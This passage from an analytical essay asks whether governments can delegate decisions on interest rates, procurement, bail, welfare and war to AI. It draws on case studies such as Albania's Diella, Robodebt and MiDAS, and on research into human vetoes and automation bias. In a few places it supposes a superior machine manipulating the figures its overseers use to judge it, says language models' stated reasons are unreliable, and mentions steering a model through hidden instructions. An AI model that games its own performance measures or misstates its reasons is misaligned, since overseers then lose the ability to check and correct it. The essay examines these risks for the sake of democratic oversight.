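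If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators' questions and the government's power to replace its governor can make up for it. But all three checks, including the bank's explanations, depend on outsiders being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. If a machine is so superior that nobody can judge its performance, all three weaken at once.

Results also stop being a reliable basis for authority when a machine is far superior to the people checking it. Under Raz's theory, people may obey a ruler they don't understand as long as they can check its record. But such a machine could influence the figures people used to check it, and might be the only one able to judge whether those figures still measured anything important. An instrumentalist would then have to trust the machine's own assessment of its success.

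Rost considers the objection that a machine of this kind is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This is only a partial answer, since it shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right tests for anything else.

Rost may also overstate how much people need to understand. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have discovered, and two governments can read a draft treaty and decide whether they prefer it to their current dispute, even if they don't know how the machine produced it. But they could not check a machine's advice to attack now on the grounds that waiting would be worse, because nobody can inspect the future that the attack is meant to prevent.

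### What a people may owe to the victims

The instrumentalist's strongest reply is that people die or lose their livelihoods when governments decide badly. Suppose that elected leaders start a needless war once every 50 years on average, that a machine would start one every 100 years, and that each war kills 100,000 people. Keeping the decision in human hands would preserve the voters' equal say, but 100,000 more people would die each century.

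Many of the dead would be foreigners who never had a vote. A people's right to govern itself may include a right to make mistakes, but it is much less clear that it includes a right to make mistakes that harm other people. Enjoying driving is a poor justification to give a pedestrian's family if an automatic car would have stopped in time. If power over people needs a justification they could reasonably accept, as Estlund requires, then a democracy that shells a village also owes one to the villagers, and its wish to decide for itself is not a good one.

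The argument also applies within a country. When a government causes an avoidable recession, some of the people who lose their jobs voted against it. They can put Estlund's question to the majority and ask what made it boss. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan as saying that his case rests on an "anti-authority tenet", not on the claim that experts deserve power. He argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others, much as a defendant could object to a jury that ignored the evidence.

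Even if this is right, it doesn't give the machine a right to rule. Showing that voters are unfit to decide something doesn't show that anyone else is entitled to. The victims have a claim against the people who hold power, who may owe them the use of the best available method of deciding. If that method is a machine, those people have a duty to use it, and to stop using it if its record gets worse.

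The duty also depends on how sure voters can be that the machine is better. In the example, it would save 100,000 lives over a century. A 1% chance of a mistake that killed ten million people would cancel out that gain, and there are too few wars to rule out so small a risk from the machine's record. Those ten million people would have as strong a claim on the voters as the victims of human error. Recessions are more common and easier to measure, so there might one day be enough evidence that a machine handles them better. Voters who then kept the decision only because they liked making it could offer little justification to the people who lost their jobs.

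## Is delegating to a machine different from delegating to a central bank or a diplomat?

Delegating a decision to a published formula need not reduce citizens' control more than delegating it to a central bank. Delegating it to an AI model usually does, because people find it harder to check the model's reasons and to take the task back. A country that came to trust a machine to handle recessions could give it that one task by law without making it the country's ruler, as many countries already let a board of economists set interest rates.

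### The parity argument

None of the twelve people who vote on American interest rates holds elected office, and some serve terms of up to 14 years. A president and a few advisers run foreign policy, and diplomats bargain in private. Few people think that this makes the United States unfree. Defenders of delegation can therefore argue as follows:

1. A free society may give some public decisions to people whom voters did not choose, on certain terms.
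2. A machine could work under the same terms.
3. Citizens have no more part in a board's decisions than they would have in the machine's.
4. Giving the machine the board's job therefore takes nothing more from them.

This is a good answer to anyone whose only complaint is that nobody elected the machine. But someone who is certain that no machine should set interest rates might conclude from the same argument that an unelected board shouldn't either.

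The comparison is weaker in foreign affairs. A diplomat follows instructions that a minister can change overnight, and the minister answers to an elected leader or parliament. In many countries, the legislature must also approve a major treaty before it takes effect. A machine doing the diplomat's work could operate under the same controls, but one making the president's decisions would replace someone whom voters chose, and delegating to a central bank is not a precedent for that.

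### Tucker's terms for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out the usual terms for delegating to an independent agency in *Unelected Power* (2018). The legislature should give the agency a clear aim and limited powers. The agency should explain its decisions publicly, and elected representatives should be able to review both its performance and the arrangement itself. They must also keep the power to take the task back.

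In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank the aim of stable prices, which the government defines as 2% inflation. A committee of nine votes on the interest rate and publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

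Tucker also limits which tasks a legislature may delegate. An independent agency should not make major choices about who gains and who loses, because those belong to elected politicians. There must be a good reason to keep politicians out of the decision, such as the temptation to break their promises about inflation.

These limits count against giving decisions about war to any independent body, human or mechanical. Going to war involves major choices about who will suffer, and voters usually want their leaders to be able to change course. Deterrence is a partial exception, because an enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody can withdraw it. But a machine that carries out a nuclear threat after it has failed to deter the enemy kills millions of people, which is far worse than the recession a central bank causes by keeping its promise at the wrong moment.

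### A machine under the same terms

A machine could have clearer goals than a central bank's board. American law tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices but doesn't say how much each matters, so officials decide. A program that chooses interest rates needs explicit weights. The public would have more control over monetary policy than it has now if Congress voted on those weights, and less if a contractor picked them while tuning the software. Congress might well avoid the vote, since vague wording lets members with different priorities support the same law.

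Limiting a machine's powers is easy if its only output is an interest rate between, say, 0% and 10%. In a financial crisis, however, central banks also lend to troubled banks and buy bonds, and legislators can't list in advance every step that might be necessary. A machine with enough freedom to handle the crisis would have powers as hard to limit as those of a central bank's board.

Giving public reasons for decisions is a greater difficulty for machines. Caputo writes that American agencies must give their true reasons for a decision and may not invent a plausible justification afterwards. He suggests that tools for inspecting AI models could eventually offer a stronger guarantee of this than we have for human officials. That is possible, since nobody can directly inspect a central banker's thoughts. For now, though, a language model's stated reasons are unreliable. A central banker can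 mislead people too, but legislators can question her under oath and compare her account with those of colleagues who were present.

A program's decisions are easier to review than a committee's in one way. If legislators want to know what the program would have done in March had unemployment been a point higher, they can change the figure and run it again, provided the government has kept the exact version it used. A committee asked the same question can only guess. However, a five-to-four committee vote shows that a decision was hard, while a model's output may indicate complete confidence even when the decision was close.

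Parliament could repeal a machine's mandate as easily as a central bank's, but somebody would then have to take over the work. If Britain abolished its interest-rate committee, the Treasury could hire the committee's economists, but after twenty years of a machine setting rates, there might be few people with experience of setting them. If a company owned the model, the company could also withdraw or alter it when the government least wanted a change.

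Tucker also relies on central bankers' concern for their reputations as a safeguard, since society can honour those who keep to their mandate and shame those who don't. Software has no reputation to protect, although it also can't be swayed by the prospect of a well-paid job at a commercial bank. The people who build and maintain it can be influenced by both, so the terms of delegation would have to bind them as well.

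### Thermometers and administrative law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the existing principles of American administrative law, which courts use to control government agencies, can mostly accommodate automation. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature must show that her thermometer is accurate, but she doesn't have to explain how it works. By the same reasoning, an agency could justify using an AI system by describing the system's aim and general design and showing that it performs at least as well as the officials it replaces.

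Coglianese also thinks that automation suits the purposes of administrative law, which developed largely to restrain officials who might be biased, lazy or corrupt. He worries, though, about the loss of human sympathy. He would rather give people a right to have someone listen to them than a right to a human decision, because the human decision may be worse.

The thermometer is a good model for systems that measure something. If a company disputes the reading, an inspector can bring a second thermometer. No such check can settle whether a country should accept higher unemployment to reduce inflation. Even for measurements, courts sometimes want more than a general assurance of accuracy. In 2017 a federal court sided with Houston teachers who objected that they could lose their jobs over a secret algorithm's scores without being able to check the calculation. The parties later settled.

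Judges often can't tell whether an expert agency reached the right answer, so they check how it decided. In what American lawyers call "hard look" review, a court asks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons for its choice. Agencies must usually also announce proposed rules and invite public comment. Caputo, who writes about using AI systems to help govern AI, would apply similar requirements to those systems. A system that proposed a rule would have to consider and answer public comments, which would produce a record that a court could check even if no judge could have designed the rule.

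Caputo also draws on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs very explicit permission from Congress to decide a matter of great importance. He suggests that people might have to design the rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or closely instruct and oversee any AI that designs them. If the doctrine applied to public decisions generally, Congress could let a machine set interest rates by passing a clear statute, but a vague law about national security could not authorise a machine to start a war.

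He acknowledges that his lessons are preliminary, and they fit some fields much better than others. American law exempts military and foreign affairs from the usual duty to consult the public about new rules, and courts have mostly declined to second-guess interest-rate decisions. Administrative law could therefore control a machine that awarded disability benefits much more closely than one that ran monetary policy or diplomacy.

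### Locke on lawmaking and foreign affairs

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws to anyone else, because the people gave it power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators" (section 141). He thinks that laws fixed in advance cannot direct war, peace and alliances nearly as well as they direct affairs at home, because the right decision depends on what foreigners do (section 147). He concludes that foreign policy must depend largely on the prudence of whoever is in charge of it.

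A fixed formula satisfies the first claim. When Congress tied pensions to prices, it made the law itself and left only the arithmetic to a computer. The second claim explains why a formula would be a bad way to run foreign policy. If a statute required the navy to fire on any foreign ship within five miles of a certain port, an enemy that knew the rule could send a passenger ferry across the line and blame the country for the deaths.

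A flexible AI model could recognise the ferry and hold fire. But the discretion that makes it better suited to foreign affairs also makes it harder to authorise at home. If a model revised the tax code every month according to its own judgement of the public good, it would be making laws, and the legislature would have transferred its lawmaking power, which Locke forbids.

Locke does not treat foreign policy as lawmaking, so section 141 doesn't directly prevent a president from handing it to a machine. But his reasoning still seems to apply. He thinks the public chose particular people to hold power in trust, and that they can't simply pass it on. A president who sends an ambassador to negotiate keeps that trust because he can reject what the ambassador brings back, but he would give it away if he bound himself to follow a model's decision about war.

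Defenders of parity can reply that modern states break Locke's rule constantly. A central bank's regulations bind lenders much as statutes do, and legislatures justify this by claiming to have settled the main question and left only details to the experts. If that justifies delegating to officials, it should also justify delegating to software. Locke offers no reason to treat software more harshly, because his test is how much the legislature decided for itself. A statute that let either an official or a model settle the main question would fail that test.

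### Authorising a decision

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives a different reason for limiting delegation. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. Even if the employer was about to request the same furniture, she can still feel wronged. If she had told the assistant to decide such things alone, he would not have wronged her, but she still would not have made the decision herself.

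Slater imagines an AI called Landru, which studies what everyone wants and designs better policies than politicians do. Politicians start to copy its proposals. Later, one of them departs from its advice with bad results, and citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on. Slater assumes that the policies are excellent and match what people would choose if well informed, but thinks the society has still lost some of its autonomy, because its members no longer shape their common life through their own decisions.

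He doesn't think one referendum, or a vote every fifty years, would solve this. A person is autonomous over the course of a life, not at a single moment, and he thinks the same is true of a society. People must therefore authorise important decisions regularly. They must also know something about the reasons for these decisions, since they can hardly take responsibility for a policy they know nothing about. Not every citizen has to follow the explanation, as long as some people can follow it and explain it to the rest.

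On this view, a central bank can be acceptable. Slater allows that in some contexts the public may only need to indicate a general direction, and voters can do that by electing legislators who keep or change the bank's mandate. A machine that set interest rates could meet the same standard if economists understood its reasoning. Slater's argument therefore supports treating a machine like a central bank when it has a single task and a mandate that voters can revisit, but it rules out Landru.

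Slater's assumption that a nation's autonomy resembles a person's is open to doubt. If 52% of voters approve a machine's mandate, the other 48% have not authorised the machine the way an employer authorises an assistant. They may still have reason to accept the result, but that reason must come from the fairness of the vote.

### Keeping language models out of the vote

Lazar and Manuali (2024) also focus on the fairness of the vote in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They examine proposals to use language models to summarise public comments, find common ground, predict how individuals would vote and guide discussions. They conclude that such models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because of the effect on the people who lose.

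Anyone can understand a count of votes, and a person who has watched the count has a reason to accept defeat. When a language model reads everyone's opinions and writes a compromise, the losers can't reproduce or inspect the process. They also can't be sure nobody steered the model, for example by hiding instructions in the text it read. In one experiment that Lazar and Manuali discuss, 84% of participants said a statement the system assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali reply that people would be more demanding if the result were to become law.

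Human summaries of public comments can be biased too, and Lazar and Manuali accept that models could become good enough to help with this work. They want a higher standard for machines because one model's bias can affect far more cases than one civil servant's. They are more hopeful about informal uses, such as helping citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

The objection is to a machine taking over the passing of laws, not to a machine setting interest rates under a law that elected legislators passed. A central bank has authority because people made a decision that its opponents could watch, contest and later reverse. If a language model worked out what the public wanted and wrote the mandate, no such decision would give authority to the machine that set the rates.

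### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to test the parity argument in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which noted that the government had given no details of how people would supervise the system. Corruption in public contracts has long held back Albania's attempt to join the European Union. Rama calls Albania a "country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and argues that technology has no friends to favour (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, 2026).

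Diella was already working as an assistant on the state's public services website. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government page that appears in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Issuing a family certificate to someone entitled to one is useful but involves hardly any judgement.

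The plan for procurement was more modest than the announcement. El País quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who helped build the system, said it was meant to draft tender terms, evaluate the criteria that bidders must meet and estimate a price limit. Whoever accepted a suggestion would be responsible for it.

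This is only decision support, but it can influence who wins. If a draft requires bidders to have built three bridges in the past five years, and only one Albanian company has, the official who opens the bids has little left to decide.

No report since then suggests that Diella has awarded a contract. In October 2026 the economy minister was still promising that procurement would begin using AI that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that on 17 November the government presented a new centralised system in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

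A machine has no relatives to favor, but it depends on people who may have them. According to El País, prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The allegations do not concern Diella's own output, but they show why a state cannot make procurement honest just by replacing the official who signs the contracts.

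### The constitutional objection to Diella

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". They argued the president had exceeded his powers, because only parliament can create a structure of ministerial rank (NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025)). They also said the decrees broke the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

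The Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, as summarised in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The majority held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and contained no general rule of the kind it could review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions. The court did not decide whether Diella's appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, and the appointment remains in force.

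The court described Diella as a software platform with no legal personality, neither a member of the cabinet nor a ministry. Using such a tool cannot create or transfer a public power, and the official or body that holds the power by law remains responsible for what it does with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further conditions close to Tucker's, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

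Two dissenting judges argued that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that the government could not excuse calling Diella a minister by saying it was a matter of image. The majority in effect answered that Albania does not have an AI minister, even though the government calls Diella one.

If so, Albania has not delegated the award of contracts to a machine, and its experience can't show whether doing so would harm citizens. But the ruling does identify a legal difference that is missing from the parity argument. A central bank can hold powers in its own name, and people can sue it or summon its governor, whereas Diella can hold no powers, so an official must take responsibility for everything it does. Parliament could narrow the difference by passing a law that required officials to choose the winner by a published formula, since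 the power would then come from the law.

Responsibility could be hard to assign even if an official approves every decision. Suppose Diella recommends a price limit that is far too high, an official approves it in good faith, and the state overpays by millions. The ruling makes the official or their institution answerable. But the official may have had no practical way to spot the error, while the agency that built the system and the prime minister who runs it could both say that the official signed the contract.

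## Does a human veto keep the decision in human hands?

A human veto keeps a decision in human hands only when the person holding the veto can use it. An Albanian official who signs a contract on Diella's advice may have no practical way to spot a mistake.

The case for a veto is that if a system can't act until a person agrees, that person has the last word and voters know whom to blame. Governments can use an approval rule, under which the system waits until somebody says yes, or an objection rule, under which it goes ahead unless somebody says no in time. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes weapons that work under an objection rule, detecting targets and firing on them while the operator has only a "time-restricted veto". The difference matters most when the operator is confused or overloaded, because hesitation stops the attack under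 an approval rule but permits it under an objection rule.

The argument that a veto keeps the decision in human hands assumes that the person has enough time. An officer with 20 seconds to stop a missile can do little more than look at the screen. The argument also assumes that she has information from a source other than the machine. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, argues that oversight may be an illusion when people have only the machine's information. The officer also needs the competence to judge what she sees and the standing to refuse. If a wrong refusal would end her career and a wrong approval would be blamed on the system, she will probably approve.

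Bode warns that a person without these advantages may have no real influence on the decision. Even a reviewer who has them has less control than someone who makes the decision from the start, because she can reject the system's proposals but can't choose what it proposes.

### When review adds errors

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's computer makes 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 are wrong. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4.8 minutes per case. They catch 40% of the wrong recommendations, which removes 20 errors, but they also reject 10% of the 950 right ones, which adds 95. The reviewers therefore increase the agency's daily errors from 50 to 125.

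These reviewers aren't especially careless. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so rejecting even a fairly small share of the right ones adds more errors than the reviewers catch. Review reduces errors only when *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*r*, where *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of right ones that they reject.

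| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 125 |
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 29 |
| 200 | 40% | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 40% | 10% | 250 |

The original reviewers make no difference to the total when 200 recommendations are wrong, and they help when 300 are wrong. Review by the same people therefore becomes less useful as the machine improves.

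Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the recommendations were to attack suspected enemy positions, hitting a school would be far worse than missing a chance to hit a missile launcher. The original reviewers would prevent 20 wrong attacks but also block 95 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a missed one. A veto over nuclear weapons could be worth having even if officers were usually wrong to use it.

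### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on how people use a veto comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges, who could overrule it for any reason, did so in 18% of cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

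A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, whatever her skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. As in the New York bail study, they relied on courts assigning similar defendants to different judges. Missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more common under the judges than they would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule it.

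The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. So independent information helped only the judges who could tell which of it mattered.

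These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the results may be weak evidence about unhurried review. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated that a different tool deciding alone would have done worse than the judges. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues still reports that 90% of the judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm.

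Pressure on judges also affects whether they follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A recommendation can also make leniency safer for the judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on official advice, for example, may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

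### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or act on bad advice because the machine gave it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a precise way to measure the second error, by counting how often people abandon a correct initial answer for the machine's wrong one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study each partly or fully obscured image. After answering, they usually received a suggestion, right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

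People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates combine good suggestions with bad ones, and switching to the right answer isn't a sign of bias. The participants were also members of the public identifying imaginary aircraft, so the experiment can't establish how often trained crews would switch to a wrong answer.

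Crews do sometimes trust automated systems too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to three deaths. The military's usual practice was to keep to the automated settings, so the mistakes came from that practice as well as from individuals' trust in the system.

More recent research is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort or if they liked AI. Bode says that stress makes automation bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies of time pressure have found conflicting results, which may depend on the task.

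People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. Participants also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. A reviewer can therefore overrule good advice and also fail to check bad advice, which is how the invented reviewers added so many errors.

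### Supervising AI agents

Someone reviewing a risk score checks one number, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task and ask its user to approve many of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

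Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. People who rely on such systems for long periods may also lose the skill to supervise them. If developers train later models on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach those models to repeat the mistakes that users approved.

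The paper argues for a position and draws on many kinds of evidence, including users' own accounts, so it is better at explaining how supervision fails than at measuring how often. It still gives reason to doubt that more approval requests make an agent safer.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest automating the cases in which the AI is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's full prediction. Suppose the invented benefits agency sent its reviewers only 100 uncertain cases a day, and these contained 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations. Reviewers would have 48 minutes for each case instead of 4.8. Even if they were no more accurate than before, they would catch 16 errors and add 6, leaving 40 errors across all 1,000 cases. The agency would make fewer mistakes, but it would give up its veto over the other 900 cases, and any errors the AI made confidently would go unreviewed.

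### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes most human checks and ignores the rest. From 2015 the government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

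Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with steady incomes. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had correctly reported earning nothing. It would then conclude that she had been overpaid.

Under the old process, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt instead required the person to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the system could use the average to calculate a debt. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

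Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method had no proper legal basis. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later cancelled individual debts for the same reason, but the department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method. The tribunal had the independence and competence to say no, but its rulings did not bind the scheme as a whole, so they protected only the people who had appealed.

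In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. Some of the people who had been charged may have owed something, but the averages couldn't prove it. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

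### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further by accusing people of fraud. From October 2013 it compared unemployment claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a person's earnings over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. When it found a mismatch, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the person had intended to deceive the state. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

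A state review later examined the findings made before the agency stopped fully automated decisions in 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong, and staff had been involved in nearly 10,000 of them. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, which suggests that they helped, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even weak review helps when a machine is usually wrong. If 850 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the hypothetical reviewers would reduce the errors to 525. But even with staff involved, 44% of the fraud findings were false, so the process was hardly under control.

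The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million, nearly a decade after some of them were accused. Courts could correct both scandals because every victim had a record of a particular debt or accusation to challenge, but that remedy isn't available for decisions about interest rates or wars.

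### Making a veto work

The most detailed proposals for protecting human judgement in decisions about war come from an Australian National University project. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy briefs by more than 20 researchers.

Neil Renic wants governments to protect time for review by leaving some slack in the process, even though it looks inefficient. He suggests speeding up simulated crises in virtual reality to find the point at which people stop exercising real judgement. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that institutions may shorten checks that people have come to see as redundant, which would turn one person's automation bias into official procedure.

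Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a permanent "challenge function" to give decision-makers independent information, with staff whose job is to question AI-assisted intelligence. In the case of the Chinese ship, someone in that role might have asked, before aircraft took off, where the claim about nuclear components came from. Ashley Deeks adds that contracts should let defence departments examine a system's data, training and limitations.

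Davis wants decisions made by senior officers and intelligence specialists who have enough training in AI to interpret its output, not by technicians. She would also prohibit governments from automating the decision to use force. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the training should be designed carefully, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. A one-day course might give officers more confidence in the system without teaching them when it fails.

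The proposals do least to give people the standing to refuse. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of legal, technical and ethical experts to advise them. Neither measure would do much for a junior analyst who delays an operation and turns out to be wrong. She would need a rule that protects reasonable refusals, and superiors who investigate careless approvals as seriously as mistaken refusals.

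### Rivalry and the shrinking veto

Rival states may shorten human review even if neither wants to. Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, each give an officer ten minutes to check a warning of attack before their forces respond, and either could cut this to one minute. In the table, higher numbers are better and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps ten minutes | B cuts to one |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps ten minutes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
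| A cuts to one | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its review, A gains an advantage by cutting its own. If B cuts, A must cut too or fall behind. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping their reviews. Osonde Osoba describes a similar danger in Erskine's collection. In his hypothetical scenario, procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions so much that its threats no longer deter an enemy.

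This result depends on the numbers. A state with one minute to check a warning is more likely to start a war by mistake, and it would suffer in that war. If this risk took two points from any state that cut its review, keeping ten minutes would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Speed also matters less to a state whose weapons would survive a first strike, since it can wait and still retaliate. Benjamin Zala suggests that AI could help by making states more confident that their forces would survive.

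But governments can misjudge these risks, and each may believe that the other has already cut its review. Zala and Luba Zatsepina therefore recommend regular talks, information exchanges and joint safety research. An inspector can confirm that an officer is present but not that the officer has time to think, so a promise to keep a human in charge is hard to verify.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, extends the argument from armies to society as a whole. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, but also because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need workers and customers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation.

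If AI does most of the work people now do, and does it more cheaply, people lose some of the influence that work gives them. Companies and states that insist on using people then fall behind those that don't. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can also spend the money on lobbying against rules that would slow it down. This can happen without any machine seizing power, and every step may look sensible to the person who approves it. People might keep all their formal rights to say no while it becomes easier for institutions to ignore them.

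One objection is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. As long as people can vote and own property, they could live on the wealth that machines produce. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and who expect to be pensioners themselves.

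Another objection is that AI systems loyal to their users could warn people when they were losing influence and help them organise. But a loyal system might also advise each company to replace its staff before its competitors did. That would be good advice for each company, even if everyone would be better off if they all waited.

The argument is still a prediction about incentives, and nobody has measured the whole process. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their governments rely less on taxing citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway, a stable democracy with a large public fund, shows that a government can stay responsive to people whose taxes it needs less. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it didn't hand over its civil service or army to the oil industry.

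## Which decisions should stay with people?

No single rule separates the decisions people should keep from those they can safely give to a machine. Five main proposals would all leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people, but they differ on bail and sanctions. A veto is often too weak to keep people in control, so governments also need to settle in advance which decisions a machine may never make by itself.

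### People set the ends and machines find the means

Under one proposal, people choose the government's aims and a machine works out how to achieve them. Nobody is an expert on what a country should aim for, so all citizens have an equal claim to decide. The question of how to run a bus network most cheaply, by contrast, has better and worse answers. German administrative law contains a version of this idea. Since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and an official would have had no discretion.

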